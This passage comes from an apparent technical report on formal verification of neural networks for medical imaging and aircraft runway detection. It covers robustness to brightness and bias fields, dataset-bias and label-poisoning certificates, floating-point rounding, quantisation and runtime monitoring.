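The coefficients $a_{st}$ determine the shape of the field, and the order $k$ limits how sharply it can vary. The full version adds a second polynomial of the same form with its own coefficients. With $k = 0$, the formula reduces to the earlier change of contrast and brightness, $a\,x_0 + b$. For example, suppose a simple sloped field multiplies the $i$-th pixel in a row of four by $0.9 + 0.2\,(i/4)$. The multipliers are 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1, so if all four pixels start at 0.5, the row becomes 0.475, 0.5, 0.525 and 0.55.

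For a fixed scan, the formula is linear in the coefficients, so it can be added as an extra layer at the front of the network, like the change of contrast and brightness. A third-order field on a two-dimensional image has 16 coefficients for the multiplication and 16 for the addition, so the verifier has 32 inputs instead of many thousands of pixels.

Henriksen and co-authors built the multiplicative version into VeriNetBF, a verifier presented in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021). Because there are so few inputs, the tool can also split their ranges, as verifiers do for ACAS Xu. It analysed networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, about 800 times as many ReLUs as in the Airbus taxiing classifier. The networks were trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10, larger ones from ImageNet, or MRI scans from fastMRI, New York University's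 public collection. The method can therefore handle large classifiers, including ones for MRI, but these figures do not measure how many scans were provably robust. The classifiers also give each image a single label rather than an outline.

Having few inputs gives no advantage if the verifier uses plain interval bounds, which do not record that all pixel values change together. Henriksen and Lomuscio proved that the final bounds for a uniform change of brightness are then the same as for independent noise of the same size. They therefore designed certified training that keeps the bounds as formulas in terms of the coefficients. Networks trained this way were more accurate than networks trained with the interval method and had up to 31% higher certified robustness against bias fields.

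Some current software still treats pixels as independent. Verivital's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for Vanderbilt University's NNV tool, gives each pixel its own range of bias-field values. If the range is 0.9 to 1.1, the scans being checked include some in which one pixel is 10% darker and its neighbour 10% brighter, which no smooth field could produce. A proof is still valid, but a counterexample may be a scan that no machine could record. The tutorial treats gamma correction, which raises every intensity to the same power, in the same way. To save time, it first runs the network on the unmodified image and on the darkest and brightest versions, and skips the slower analysis if any of them gets the wrong label.

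### Pixel noise or a brightness shift?

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, compared independent pixel noise with a brightness shift that is the same for every pixel. They used images of only 28 by 28 pixels: chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, and skin photographs showing seven types of lesion. For each setting, they ran two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, on 20 correctly classified images, which makes 40 runs. These are the results for the two convolutional networks:

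| Network | Largest change, in brightness levels out of 255 | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Noise, 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Chest X-ray | Noise, 3 | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Brightness, 5 | 31 | 4 | 5 |
| Chest X-ray | Brightness, 10 | 6 | 19 | 15 |
| Skin lesion | Noise, 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Skin lesion | Noise, 5 | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| Skin lesion | Brightness, 5 | 8 | 21 | 11 |
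| Skin lesion | Brightness, 10 | 0 | 26 | 14 |

The researchers conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than noise does, but most of the brightness shifts they tested were also larger. At 5 levels, the only size they used for both, the verifiers proved robustness in 8 brightness runs and 4 noise runs. Noise of up to 5 levels includes the case where every pixel shifts by the same amount, so any counterexample for brightness is also one for noise. On the same images, a network therefore can't be more robust to noise than to brightness shifts of equal size. Some of the 22 undecided noise runs probably have counterexamples that neither tool found.

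Elboher and colleagues reached the opposite ranking for the Airbus classifier, but they tested it with much heavier noise. Neither ranking means much until someone measures how much brightness and noise vary between scanners and tests with changes of those sizes. The chest X-ray results do show that proofs of robustness to noise of 3 levels do not guarantee robustness to a brightness shift of 10, which may well be a realistic difference in exposure.

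The two verifiers never contradicted each other. Marabou did not settle 71 cases within its two-minute limit, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of them, 62 with a counterexample. The study's counterexample totals differ, 145 in one count and 160 in another, so individual figures may be slightly off.

### A kidney outline, voxel by voxel

Stuart and Duggirala verified a U-Net that outlines kidneys. They extended star sets to three dimensions and called the result TensorStars. A TensorStar's anchor (the paper's name for the centre) and generators are all complete volumes. To let a single voxel vary, they set it to 0 in the anchor and add a generator that is 1 at that voxel and 0 elsewhere. A convolution, the weighted sum that a U-Net applies around every voxel, changes the anchor and the generators but not the constraints.

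For each ReLU that can switch, the verifier adds a new variable, as in NNV's approximate analysis. In the paper's example, the incoming value is $-1 + \alpha$, with the coefficient $\alpha$ between −2 and 2, so it can be as low as −3 and as high as 1. The constraints on the new variable $\beta$ are then

$$\beta \ge 0,\quad \beta \ge -1 + \alpha,\quad \beta \le \frac{\alpha + 2}{4}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the true output is 0, but the constraints allow any value up to 0.75. Finding the lowest and highest incoming values requires solving two linear programs for each voxel.

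At a skip connection, the verifier has to join a copied volume to one that has passed through more layers. It can keep the coefficients the two volumes share or give the copy new ones. Suppose both volumes contain the value $\alpha$ at some voxel and the next layer subtracts one from the other. With shared coefficients the result is 0, but with new ones it ranges from −4 to 4. The researchers still chose new coefficients because this let them drop generators that contain only zeros, which sped up the calculation.

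At the end, the verifier compares the bounds for each voxel with the threshold for "kidney". If the whole range is on one side, the voxel's class is certain. It is either the same as in the network's outline of the unmodified scan or provably different. If the range includes the threshold, the voxel is unstable. The researchers summarise the result as

$$\text{fragility} = \frac{\text{number of fragile voxels}}{\text{number of kidney voxels}},$$

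where a voxel is fragile if at least one image in the set changes its class. They divide by the kidney's voxels because the background would otherwise dominate the ratio. As a result, fragility can exceed 1 if enough background voxels turn into kidney.

The researchers trained the network, which has about 460,000 ReLUs, on 30 cases from KiTS, a public collection of CT scans of kidney tumours, and shrank each volume from 128 voxels per side to 32. They then tested three disturbances on three scans. In the first, the brightest voxels lose nearly all their intensity. The paper calls this darkening, but in its example a voxel with an intensity of 200 ends up between 0 and 1, which is practically black. The second imitates beam hardening, an effect that makes the centre of a CT image too dark. The third overwrites a small patch.

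| Scan | Disturbance | Provably changed voxels | Unstable voxels | Fragility | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Brightest 4 voxels blackened | 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 1 hour |
| 35 | Brightest 50 voxels blackened | 41 | 1 | 0.25 | 35 hours |
| 35 | Centre of one layer darkened by 50 to 51 | 18 | 1 | 0.11 | 18 hours |
| 36 | Centre of one layer darkened by 50 to 51 | 27 | 1 | 0.19 | 84 hours |
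| 37 | Centre of one layer darkened by 50 to 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.33 | 15 hours |
| 36 | Patch three voxels wide set to 100 to 102 | 39 | 3 | 0.28 | 159 hours |

The paper's main result is that changing less than 3% of the input voxels can cause up to 20% to be misclassified. The 3% probably refers to beam hardening, which changes a single layer (3.1% of the volume) except for its edges. The 20% is relative to the kidney, and for scan 36 it amounts to 28 of the volume's 32,768 voxels.

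This 20% is a demonstrated failure rather than an upper bound, because 27 of those 28 voxels change class for every image in the set. The table also contains worse cases, up to 33%. These ratios are approximate because the paper's count of kidney voxels varies between tests of the same scan, when it should be fixed.

These sets contain only disturbed versions of the scan. If a set included the original, no voxel could change class for every image in it. The beam-hardening set covers a range of just one intensity unit. Running the network once on scan 36 darkened by 50 would have revealed the same 27 wrong voxels within seconds. The proof also shows that those voxels are wrong for every darkening between 50 and 51. When the researchers widened the range to between 50 and 150 and included more layers, the computer ran out of memory. Runs on larger patches did not finish within a week.

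One positive result was a proof that blackening the brightest voxel in scan 36 does not change the outline. In other tests, errors appeared in layers that the disturbance had not touched, so a developer who checked only the disturbed layer would miss them.

Stuart and Duggirala could not run α,β-CROWN on their network, and the tool's developers confirmed that they had not tested it on three-dimensional inputs. The researchers also note that the usual specification format cannot link voxels through one shared variable, which is needed for beam hardening. Adding a first layer like the one for bias fields should solve this in any verifier that accepts volumes. Resolution is a bigger obstacle. The goal is 512 voxels per side, or 4,096 times as many voxels as in the experiment, and the researchers estimate that this requires at least a thousandfold gain in efficiency.

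### Brain lesions and larger networks

A Vanderbilt poster from November 2024, Johnson, Oguz and colleagues' *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis*, describes formal guarantees on the worst-case performance of networks that outline lesions in three-dimensional MRI scans. The lesions come from multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages the brain and spinal cord. The task is close to this report's lesion example, and the project plans to evaluate scans from different hospitals. However, the poster does not give the network sizes or the share of voxels proved stable, so it is hard to tell how strong the guarantees are.

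For larger networks, the group has turned to coverage guarantees. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) analyses a U-Net with 14.8 million parameters that outlines the lungs in chest X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels. Separate guarantees for each pixel would not add up to a guarantee for the whole outline. If each of the 262,144 pixels had a 0.1% risk of leaving its bounds, the risks would sum to 262, far above 1.

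Their method bounds all pixels together. It runs the network on 4,000 random variations of one X-ray and treats each output as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. It compresses these points to their main directions of variation, then builds their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. As in NNV's conformal method, it then runs new variations (8,000 here) and enlarges the hull enough to cover all but the worst one. A pixel counts as robust if it keeps its original class in every output in the enlarged hull.

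The method guarantees, with 99.7% confidence, that at least 99.9% of random variations stay within the bounds. An analysis took an average of 5.6 minutes for the lung network and 9.8 minutes for a retinal imaging network with 5.5 million parameters. The running time hardly depends on how many pixels vary or by how much, so the method can cover disturbances of the entire image. However, the guarantee still applies only to random disturbances, not to the worst case.

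### What does a clinician gain?

A limit on how many voxels can change gives a limit on the error in volume. If at most $k$ voxels change class and each has volume $v$, then

$$|V(x') - V(x)| \le k\,v,$$

where $k$ must include the unstable voxels. This is useful for follow-up scans. If a lesion seems to have grown by 20% and a proof shows that uneven brightness can change its measured volume by at most 5%, uneven brightness alone cannot explain the growth.

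Radiotherapy is less straightforward. Planners outline healthy organs so that they can keep the dose to each one low, and Stuart and Duggirala note that neural networks often draw these outlines. Suppose the treatment plan is fixed and no voxel receives more than $D_{\max}$. If $k$ of an organ's $n$ voxels disappear from its outline, the calculated mean dose changes by at most

$$\frac{k}{n}\,D_{\max}.$$

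With a maximum dose of 60 gray, a fragility of 0.03 allows an error of 1.8 gray. A fragility of 0.33 allows about 20 gray, which is more than the mean dose planners usually accept for the kidneys.

There is no such limit for the highest dose within an organ, because the one voxel missing from the outline may be the one that gets the most radiation. This matters for the spinal cord, where overdosing a small section can cause paralysis. The plan isn't fixed either, because planning software aims the beams according to the outlines. A wrong outline can therefore change the dose itself, and nobody has a simple formula for that change.

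For a diagnosis, the location of the changed voxels matters more than their number. Doctors diagnose multiple sclerosis partly from where lesions appear, so losing one lesion of three voxels could matter more than losing thirty voxels from the rim of a large one. A manufacturer could write a better requirement, for example that every outlined lesion keeps at least half of its voxels and that no new lesion appears. Tools that report the status of each voxel already provide most of the information needed to check this.

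Hospitals also have more time for analysis than aircraft do, because a radiotherapy plan can take days to prepare. Software could analyse the patient's own scan before treatment and mark the voxels whose class depends on scanner effects. The proof would then cover that patient's scan instead of only test images. A five-minute analysis would fit easily into this schedule, but a 159-hour one would not.

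The strongest reason for caution is that networks often have bigger problems than instability. *Benchmarking and Explaining Deep Learning Cortical Lesion MRI Segmentation in Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) tested networks on small lesions in the brain's outer layer, using 656 scans from four institutions. Their F1 score, which combines missed lesions and false alarms, was 0.64 on data like the training data and 0.5 on data from elsewhere. A network that finds 64 of 100 lesions and reports 36 false ones scores 0.64. It would still miss 36 lesions even if a verifier proved a fragility of zero around every scan.

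## What can a proof say when the dataset may be biased?

A proof can show that a network does not rely on a particular shortcut, that it gives the same answer for two people who differ only in a characteristic such as sex, or that a few wrong labels in the training data could not have changed a prediction. Someone first has to describe the suspected bias, so none of these proofs can reveal a bias that nobody thought of. Only the proofs about shortcuts apply readily to scans and camera images.

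### How the hospital gets into the prediction

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They then tested the networks on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

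Even the 0.931 is misleading. The same network reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. If $a$ is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ is the share of all other X-rays that do, its AUC is

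$$\frac{1 + a - b}{2}.$$

In the full dataset, $a$ is 0.915 and $b$ is 0.201, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on their test set.

A network can exploit the difference only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from each of the two hospitals. The labels that mark a patient's left or right side helped, but so did many other parts of the image.

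To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each source and varied only how many had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both sources, the network did about equally well on X-rays from the two sources combined and on X-rays from Indiana. When one source had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on the combined X-rays but not on those from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its AUC of 0.815 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885).

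DeGrave, Janizek and Lee described a similar failure in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021). Developers had often collected X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from different sources, and their networks learned to recognize the source. The networks looked accurate until the researchers tested them on X-rays from new hospitals.

Newer methods have related problems. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained six methods to flag anything unusual, using nearly 3,000 MRI scans of healthy people. On scans of other healthy people, all six wrongly flagged more tissue in men than in women, and more in older people than in younger ones.

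### When the labels are wrong too

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a network reported "no finding" for a patient who was ill, using 707,626 X-rays from three public datasets. In the largest dataset, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. In the NIH dataset, it happened most to men and to patients over 80, though the figure for the oldest group is based on a few dozen X-rays.

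The groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would have increased both, so the networks must be selectively classifying these patients as healthy. Real differences in how often groups are ill could also contribute to this pattern, because a network learns to give lower scores to a group with less illness.

The labels may also be biased. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether the software worked equally well for every group. The radiologists may have made mistakes too. Suppose 100 patients in a group are ill, radiologists record the illness in 80, and the network detects it in 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Measured against the labels, the network misses 10% of ill patients, but it actually misses 28%.

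Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, still perform differently across groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that underdiagnosis rates differ by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

A network can detect a patient's race from medical images even when the dataset does not record it. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. The networks did so with high accuracy, but the researchers could not find an image feature that explained this. A network that can recognise race could use it in a diagnosis, but does not necessarily do so.

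### A runway dataset with gaps

Runway datasets can have similar gaps. The first version of LARD, for example, lacked airports with several runways. Suppose another dataset contains 9,800 daylight images and 200 taken at dusk, and a detector finds the runway in 99% of the daylight images and 60% of the dusk ones. On a test set with the same mixture, it succeeds 98.2% of the time. For an airline that makes half of its winter landings at dusk and the rest in daylight, it would succeed on only 79.5% of them.

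This gap is easy to find if someone records the time of each photograph, but a gap in a property that nobody thought to record is harder to notice. For example, if every airport in the dataset has grass beside the runway, the detector may have learned to look for a grey strip between two green areas, and it could fail at a desert airport.

### Does the network rely on a named shortcut?

Let $T_s(x)$ be the image $x$ with a suspected shortcut changed to the setting $s$. The requirement that a classifier ignores the shortcut is

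$$\text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } s \in S,\quad \mathrm{class}(f(T_s(x))) = \mathrm{class}(f(x)).$$

The engineer has to supply $T$. For the grass, they could outline it in a photograph and shift its colour towards sand. If $g$ is the average colour of the grass and $c$ the colour of sand, each grass pixel $p$ becomes

$$x'_p = x_p + t\,(c - g),\quad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

An extra layer at the front of the network can represent this change of colour, as it can a change of brightness. The output condition could be that no predicted corner moves by more than two pixels. A proof would cover every shade between green and sand in that photograph, but not the texture of sand or sand blown across the edge of the runway.

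Engineers who know where a shortcut appears can try to prove that a model ignores it, even if they don't know what it looks like. For the scanner marker in an earlier chapter, they could let all 400 pixels in a 20-by-20 corner take any value between black and white. A successful proof would cover every logo, letter or number that fits there. Cropping the corner off is simpler, so proof is more useful for features that software cannot remove, such as the colour of the ground or a scanner's contrast.

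The features that identify the hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays are harder to deal with because they are spread across the image. A network could provably ignore the left and right labels and still recognise the hospital from the rest of the image. For race, nobody knows which features to change, so $T$ can't be defined.

Even when $T$ is right, the images in $X$ usually come from the biased dataset. An engineer might prove that a network ignores a marker on 500 scans of adults, but the proof would not cover scans of children.

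Someone also has to decide whether a feature is a shortcut. About 80% of the Mount Sinai X-rays with a record of the equipment came from portable machines, which hospitals often use for patients who are too ill to move. The type of machine therefore gives some information about a patient's health. A network that ignores it may work better at other hospitals but worse at Mount Sinai. A verifier can check whether a network ignores the type of machine or uses it, but cannot determine which is better for patients.

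*Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) looks for signs of bias without naming a shortcut. It defines a network as biased towards one class if the same noise often causes errors on inputs from another class but not on inputs from that one. The tool, FANNet+, collects many counterexamples and compares them across classes, for example in a network that predicts heart disease from patient data. A large difference may mean that the training data had too few examples of one class or that one class is naturally harder to recognise, so an engineer still has to investigate.

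### Does the network treat similar people alike?

Vanderbilt's NNV tool includes a component called FairNNV, which checks two kinds of fairness. Suppose a network's input consists of a sensitive attribute $a$, such as sex, and other features $u$, such as age and education. Counterfactual fairness, as FairNNV defines it, means that changing only the sensitive attribute never changes the prediction:

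$$\text{for every } a',\quad \mathrm{class}(f(a', u)) = \mathrm{class}(f(a, u)).$$

Individual fairness also lets the other features vary by up to $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{for every } a' \text{ and every } u' \text{ with } \|u' - u\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\quad \mathrm{class}(f(a', u')) = \mathrm{class}(f(a, u)).$$

Tumlin and colleagues tested two small networks on the Adult Census dataset, a standard set of records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The smaller network has hidden layers of 16 and 8 nodes, and the medium one has a single layer of 50. The table gives the share of people for whom FairNNV certified that the prediction stays the same:

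| Network | Only the sensitive attribute changes | Others vary by 0.01 | By 0.05 | By 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89% | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| Medium | 87% | 86% | 71% | 27% |

If the sensitive attribute has only two values, anyone can check counterfactual fairness by running the network twice. A verifier becomes necessary when the other features vary too, because there are then infinitely many combinations. Verifying the medium network took 99 seconds per person at a variation of 0.10, compared with less than a second when only the sensitive attribute changed.

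Part of the drop to 22–27% reflects how many people are close to the boundary between the two predictions, so the drop does not mean that the networks discriminate against three-quarters of people. If the features run from 0 to 1, as they often do, a change of 0.10 is about seven years of age in this dataset. Someone seven years older with slightly more education may well have a different income.

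Counterfactual fairness, by contrast, can be too easy to satisfy. A network with no input for sex satisfies it for every person, even though the network can infer sex from other entries in the census records, such as "husband" and "wife".

Scans resemble this second case, since no single input holds a patient's sex or race. To apply the definition properly, an engineer would need a picture of how the same patient's scan would look if the patient were of another sex or race. No formula gives this picture. A learned generator could produce one, but if most of the women in the dataset were healthy, it might remove signs of disease when it turned a man's scan into a woman's. Some differences in the result may also be correct, because the normal size of an organ can depend on sex.

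Proving local robustness is no substitute, because a few brightness levels of noise do not turn one patient into another.

A manufacturer can still compare certified accuracy between groups by identifying each patient's group from their records instead of from an input to the network. If a network is both correct and provably stable under contrast changes for 90% of men's scans but only 70% of women's, the manufacturer should find out why. Tumlin and colleagues plan to add group fairness to FairNNV, but the current version does not include it.

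### Would different labels have changed the prediction?

Everything so far concerns a network that has already been trained. A more ambitious proof covers the training itself. If some labels are wrong but nobody knows which, there are far too many possible corrected datasets to retrain on each one and compare the predictions. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) counts more than $10^{23}$ possibilities for a dataset with 1,000 women, of whom up to 1% may have wrongly received a negative label.

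Their method covers all of them at once for decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of simple questions. In their example, a company has records of nine job applicants with test scores between 0 and 9. It rejected all four who scored 3 or less and accepted four of the five who scored higher. The learning algorithm therefore picks the question "Is the score above 3?" The resulting tree predicts acceptance for scores above 3 because more than half of those applicants (4/5) were accepted.

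Now suppose the company may have wrongly rejected up to one Black applicant. It rejected two, who scored 1 and 8. If the label for the 8 is wrong, the share of acceptances above the line should be 5/5. If the label for the 1 is wrong, or both labels are right, the share remains 4/5. In all three cases the line stays in the same place and the share is above half, so the possible mistake cannot change the prediction for a new applicant who scores 7.

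The result depends on how much error the user allows. If any two labels could be wrong, the company might have mistakenly accepted the applicants who scored 7 and 9. With those two labels corrected, only 2/5 of the higher scorers would be accepted, and the tree would reject the new applicant.

The method can also allow for missing people. If a branch of the tree contains $n$ people, $c$ of them accepted, and up to $m$ more are missing from it, the true share is between

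$$\frac{c}{n+m} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c+m}{n+m}.$$

If one person is missing from the higher scorers, the share is still at least 4/6, but if three are missing, it could be as low as 4/8 and the prediction is no longer certain. In larger problems, different corrections to the dataset can also lead the algorithm to choose different questions. The tool keeps every question that could be the best and certifies a prediction only if all of them lead to it. This method is sound but not complete, so it may fail to certify a prediction that no correction would change.

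On census data with 32,561 training records, the tool certified 95.8% of test predictions against errors in 0.05% of the labels, or about 16 people. It certified 70.2% against errors in 0.2% of the labels, or about 65 people. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, it certified 47.8% of test predictions against errors in 0.2% of the labels and only 3% against errors in 1%.

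Certification rates can differ sharply between groups. When Meyer and colleagues allowed errors in 0.4% of the COMPAS labels, they certified predictions for 50.4% of White women and no Black people. When they assumed instead that only White people had wrongly received favourable labels, the gap nearly disappeared. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed bias, and a verifier cannot check whether that assumption is true.

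For linear regression, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, found an exact method. A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. Suppose the labels are 3 and 4 and their weights are −1 and 2. The prediction is

$$-1 \times 3 + 2 \times 4 = 5.$$

If one label may be wrong by up to 1, the worst case is an error in the second label, because it has the larger weight. The prediction then lies between 3 and 7. With thousands of labels, the method likewise picks out those with the greatest possible effect. On a census dataset, it showed that errors in 0.25% of the labels could change 18.6% of the test predictions.

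### Can this work for neural networks?

Training a neural network is much harder to analyse because each of its many steps depends on the weights from the one before. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes a way to bound every weight that training on altered data could produce. Suppose a weight starts at 1, and training subtracts 0.1 times a slope calculated from the data. If changes to the data could put the slope anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the new weight lies between 0.93 and 0.95. The next step starts from this range instead of a single number, so the range tends to grow.

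The bounds can soon become too wide to be useful. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) takes a trained network and trains it further to recognise drusen, small deposits beneath the retina, in retinal scans. When the proof allowed for changes of more than 0.02 to the pixels of about 500 scans, the guaranteed accuracy fell below the original network's accuracy. It fell faster when the proof also allowed for wrong labels.

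Another approach splits the training data into separate parts, trains a network on each part and takes a majority vote. A wrong label can then affect only one vote, as long as the split does not depend on the labels. If 80 of 100 networks vote "ill" and 20 vote "healthy", 29 wrong labels cannot change the result, because at least 51 votes for "ill" remain. This works for any type of network, but each network in this example learns from only 1% of the data, so a medical dataset with 50 patients is far too small.

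The guarantee becomes stronger if one can calculate how many wrong labels it takes to change each network's vote. If every network in the example needs at least three, the overall vote withstands 89 wrong labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates this number for extremely wide networks, whose training follows simpler mathematics. With suitable training settings, each training label adds to or subtracts from the score for a new image. Suppose the contributions are 2, 2, 2, 1 and −1, a total of 6, and a positive total means "ill". Reversing the first label lowers the total to 2, and reversing the second as well lowers it to −2. The prediction therefore withstands one wrong label but not two.

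On CIFAR-10, the new method could still certify some images when 1,000 training labels, or 2% of the total, might be wrong. The earlier voting method had certified none beyond 500. But the new method is exact only for a network of infinite width. The network in this experiment also had no non-linear step and worked on features that another network had already extracted, so it was much simpler than a U-Net.

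Many real biases introduce much more error than these methods can handle. If software mislabels 5% of 100,000 X-rays, 5,000 labels are wrong. Outlines are a further difficulty because a radiologist who always draws lesions slightly too small mislabels some voxels in every scan.

This kind of certificate also does not show that a prediction is correct. Meyer and colleagues point out that their tool may certify a model that always gives a person the wrong label. They warn of "fairwashing", where a company uses a certificate to make an unreliable system look trustworthy. If doctors missed a disease in most patients from one group, correcting a handful of labels would not change what the network learned, so the network would be certified even though it repeated the doctors' mistake.

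### When is something else a better use of effort?

Developers should start looking for unsuspected biases by testing on data from places that had no part in the training. Zech and colleagues could see that their network did worse in Indiana without knowing how it recognised a hospital. However, the new data has to include enough cases of the disease, and a new hospital may share some of the training hospitals' biases.

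Testing by subgroup is the better way to find out whether a network misses more disease in some patients than in others. US rules already require subgroup results for some detection software. To measure a miss rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 140 patients with the disease from the group. If 1% of X-rays show the disease, as in Indiana, finding them takes about 14,000 X-rays from that group. For rare diseases and small groups, developers may have to seek out patients who have the disease. The results also depend on the accuracy of the labels, so it may be worth first paying several experts to relabel a few hundred scans.

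If patients or airports are missing from the training data, somebody has to collect data on them, but adding data does not always solve the problem. Frotscher and colleagues found that additional healthy brain scans brought only modest gains. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, adding a second hospital gave the network a new shortcut because pneumonia rates at the two hospitals were so different. Developers who combine sources should balance how often the disease appears in each, or at least check performance within each one.

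A proof is the better choice once developers have identified a shortcut and can describe it with a few parameters. For the runway detector, a sensible first step would be to photograph approaches to a few desert airports. If the detector fails there, the team can add some of the images to the training set and keep the rest for testing. A proof about ground colour could then cover all the shades in between, such as that of dry grass in late summer, without a separate flight for each.

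## What does a proof leave uncovered, and what can fill the gap?

A proof covers one mathematical function, one set of inputs and one property. The aircraft's computer may produce slightly different numbers because of rounding, the camera may record an image outside the set, and the network may give a wrong answer that doesn't violate any proved property. For a full-size runway detector, there may be no proof. Engineers have a partial remedy for each problem. The remedies for rounding and for collision-avoidance tables are almost as strong as a proof. The others depend on future images resembling past ones, or on a person or another system noticing a mistake.

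### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. Near one million, neighbouring values are 0.0625 apart, so a computer that adds 0.02 to one million gets one million again. If it then subtracts one million, it gets 0 instead of 0.02.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated whether such errors can make a robustness certificate false. The certificates come from a quick test. Let $m$ be the winning class's lead over a rival in the network's scores, and let $L$ limit how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. If

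$$m > L\varepsilon$$

for every rival, no image within distance $\varepsilon$ gets a different label. (The distance here is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.) The program that ran the test was itself formally verified and calculated with exact fractions, but it assumed that the network did so too.

Murray found images that contradicted the certificates of all three networks examined, but only at distances of up to about two millionths, which are far too small to matter. A search at the usual distances found none. Murray then tampered with the network for handwritten digits, adding one million to every node in the last hidden layer and making the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel out, so the certificates stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors exceed some of the small differences between scores. The tampered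 network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the program certified 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that got a different label.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead. In simplified form, the test becomes

$$m > L\varepsilon + E,$$

where $E$ bounds the effect of rounding throughout the neighbourhood. This takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. For the original digit network, the share of images that are both correct and certified drops only from 95.40% to 95.17%. For a CIFAR-10 network it drops from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% if engineers first measure the rounding errors by running the network at higher precision. The new test certifies nothing for the tampered networks.

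The remedy works well for small, fully connected networks. Murray's program does not yet handle convolutional networks, and the theory does not cover hardware that merges operations or uses its own arithmetic. Many of the proofs in earlier chapters came from α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV, which, according to Murray, all assume exact arithmetic. A false certificate at a useful distance still seems unlikely for an untampered network in 32-bit arithmetic. It is more of a concern if an outside supplier provides the weights or if the aircraft's computer uses lower precision. With 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found contradictions at distances of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than before.

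### Quantisation

Engineers often save memory by storing each weight in 8 bits, which is a form of quantisation. This leaves 256 possible values across a layer's range, so rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, or

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 0.2\%$$

of the range. Tumlin and colleagues extended NNV's star sets to cover such changes by using generators that represent weights instead of pixels. They let every weight in one layer of a digit network vary by 0.2% and proved that 69 of 100 test images keep a safe classification. An earlier method managed 13. The other 31 images are not counterexamples, because NNV's bounds were simply too loose to settle them.

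Developers who have already chosen the rounded weights can run the quantised network on an image and see whether the label changes, or verify that network directly. A proof about ranges of weights is more useful before they choose the weights, or to cover small hardware faults that alter the stored values. The experiment changed only one layer at a time, but quantisation usually affects all of them. Allowing for changes in several layers, or in wide ones, makes the calculation much slower. NNV also does not model the fixed-point arithmetic that 8-bit hardware may use.

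### Checking the corners in flight

Most of the proofs about aircraft networks cover only images that differ slightly from particular photographs, and almost every image from a real flight will fall outside that set. A runtime monitor can instead check the network's output on each new image.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, borrowed a consistency check from satellite navigation. A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and the time. If it receives signals from more, it can test whether the extra signals agree with the rest. A runway's known dimensions provide similar spare information.

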